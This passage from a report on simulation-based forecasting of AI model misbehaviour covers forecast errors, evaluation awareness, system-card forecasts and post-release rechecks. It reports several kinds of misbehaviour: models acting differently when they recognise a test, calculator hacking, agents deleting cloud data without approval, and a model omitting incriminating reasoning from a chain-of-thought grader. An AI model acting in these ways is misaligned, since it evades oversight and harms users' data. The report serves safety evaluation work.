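Correlation also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The simulation's forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. Averaged on a log scale, the forecasts were about a third too low. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the measured rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The 92% doesn't include this error because it covers only disallowed content.

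The log score also does not match the researchers' main concern, large relative errors. It gives common behaviours much more weight, so it penalised the 21-fold error on calculator hacking less than a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts. A team that cares equally about relative errors in every category should register a score that weights them equally.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, with the new model answering prompts from its own deployment. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and A the measured rate. Then

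A/F = (S/F) × (A/S)

S/F measures the effect of the change in prompts, and A/S measures the effect of an unrealistic environment. For harassment by GPT-5.2, the published rates per 100,000 are F = 29.2, S = 37.6 and A = 56.0. The change in prompts accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the environment for a factor of 1.5, so together they make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

Across categories, the environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the one that served real users, which they have since fixed. That is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software but can't stop users from changing what they ask. Using only the most recent conversations may reduce the errors caused by those changes.

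Agents are harder to simulate because a single run may include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the team is trying to predict. The researchers therefore had a language model write the tool responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

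They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of this help. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might pick the real run more often.

Outside evaluators also lack access to the most informative conversations, which are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. When the researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. Outsiders normally cannot see the model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically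 significant. An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast, but could check it only if the developer published the measured rates.

### Evaluation awareness

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A predictor fitted to such tests will then describe how the model behaves under test, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the error. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways:

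| Measure | In traditional tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an evaluation (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |

The simulated conversations looked much more like real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, and on all three measures the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

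The first measure shows only that the model can recognise a test when someone asks. Its reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The other two show that it sometimes considers whether it is being tested without being asked, but they would miss any awareness that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Separate monitors also judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. That is evidence of a real difference in behaviour, although it depends on a monitor's reading of the reasoning.

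A team can reduce the problem by building its tests from real prompts. It should also measure awareness on both its tests and a sample of real use, and treat a large gap as a reason to doubt that its predictor will transfer. The rate in real use won't be zero, since tool errors and unexpectedly changed files can trigger such reasoning there too, according to a reply in the online discussion of the study.

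### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, and warned that the simulation sometimes had significant biases. Nobody has published a fair check of that forecast. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation had changed so much by July that the measured rates for GPT-5.5 were no longer comparable with the estimates.

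The second card forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models, so most of the sixfold drop between the cards probably comes from the changed measurement. Improving a simulation is reasonable, but the team should keep running the old version alongside the new one until it has checked the old forecasts.

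The July card reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment in ChatGPT. This tests the environment but not the forecast, because the model and prompts were not new. The closest OpenAI came to checking a forecast against outcomes was with its internal coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then monitored internal use and saw an increase of similar size, but it gave no figures for the comparison.

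A forecast of improvement also needs careful testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader looks for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the fall could come from the grader missing more misbehaviour. Checking this would require measuring the grader's sensitivity separately for each model.

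Tests can also show an increase in failures that does not appear in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that unsafe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new version of Sol, but experiments with real users showed no increase. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate the disagreement. Until someone explains the disagreement, the result with real users is not a reason to ignore the simulated one, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult and such users may be too rare to affect an online experiment.

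### Rechecking after release

The first check should follow the frozen plan exactly, with the same grader, categories and dates. The team needs a sample large enough to detect an error that matters. Suppose the team forecast 10 violations per 100,000 replies and grades 100,000 real ones. If the forecast is right and the replies are independent, there is about a 5% chance of 16 or more violations. If the true rate is twice the forecast, that chance is 84%, so 16 is a reasonable alarm level. With only 10,000 replies, the team would expect one violation and could not reliably detect a doubling.

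With 20 categories, an alarm level of this kind would produce about one false alarm per check even if every forecast were right. The team can set a higher level for routine categories, or grade a fresh sample after each alarm. It should publish every result, because a record of only the successes has the same fault as a retrospective analysis.

Later checks should run on a schedule, such as monthly, and also after any change that could affect the predictor's error. Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, world events, seasonal patterns and third-party tools can alter the mix of conversations.

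| What has changed | What to do with the predictor |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, trained in the same way | Keep the predictor and its margin, and run a frozen test on the new version |
| A new training method or a large gain in capability | Stop using it for release decisions until it passes a frozen test on the new model |
| A new tool, or much longer runs | Stop using it for tasks that involve the change, and keep it for the rest |
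| Different users or requests | Measure its error again on a recent sample |
| A new grader | Grade the same sample with both graders, and restart the record if they disagree |
| Errors larger than the margin, or no advantage over the previous release's rates after several releases | Retire it and use the simpler forecast |

The frozen plan has to specify how many releases "several releases" means. A predictor that is no better than the previous rates still has a 1 in 8 chance of winning three independent comparisons in a row, and a 1 in 32 chance of winning five. A developer that releases a model every two months would need most of a year to collect five results, so it should start recording forecasts before it needs to rely on them.

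If the predictor fails, the team can refit it to include the release it got wrong. That release then becomes training data, so the refitted predictor has to be frozen and pass a new test on the next release.
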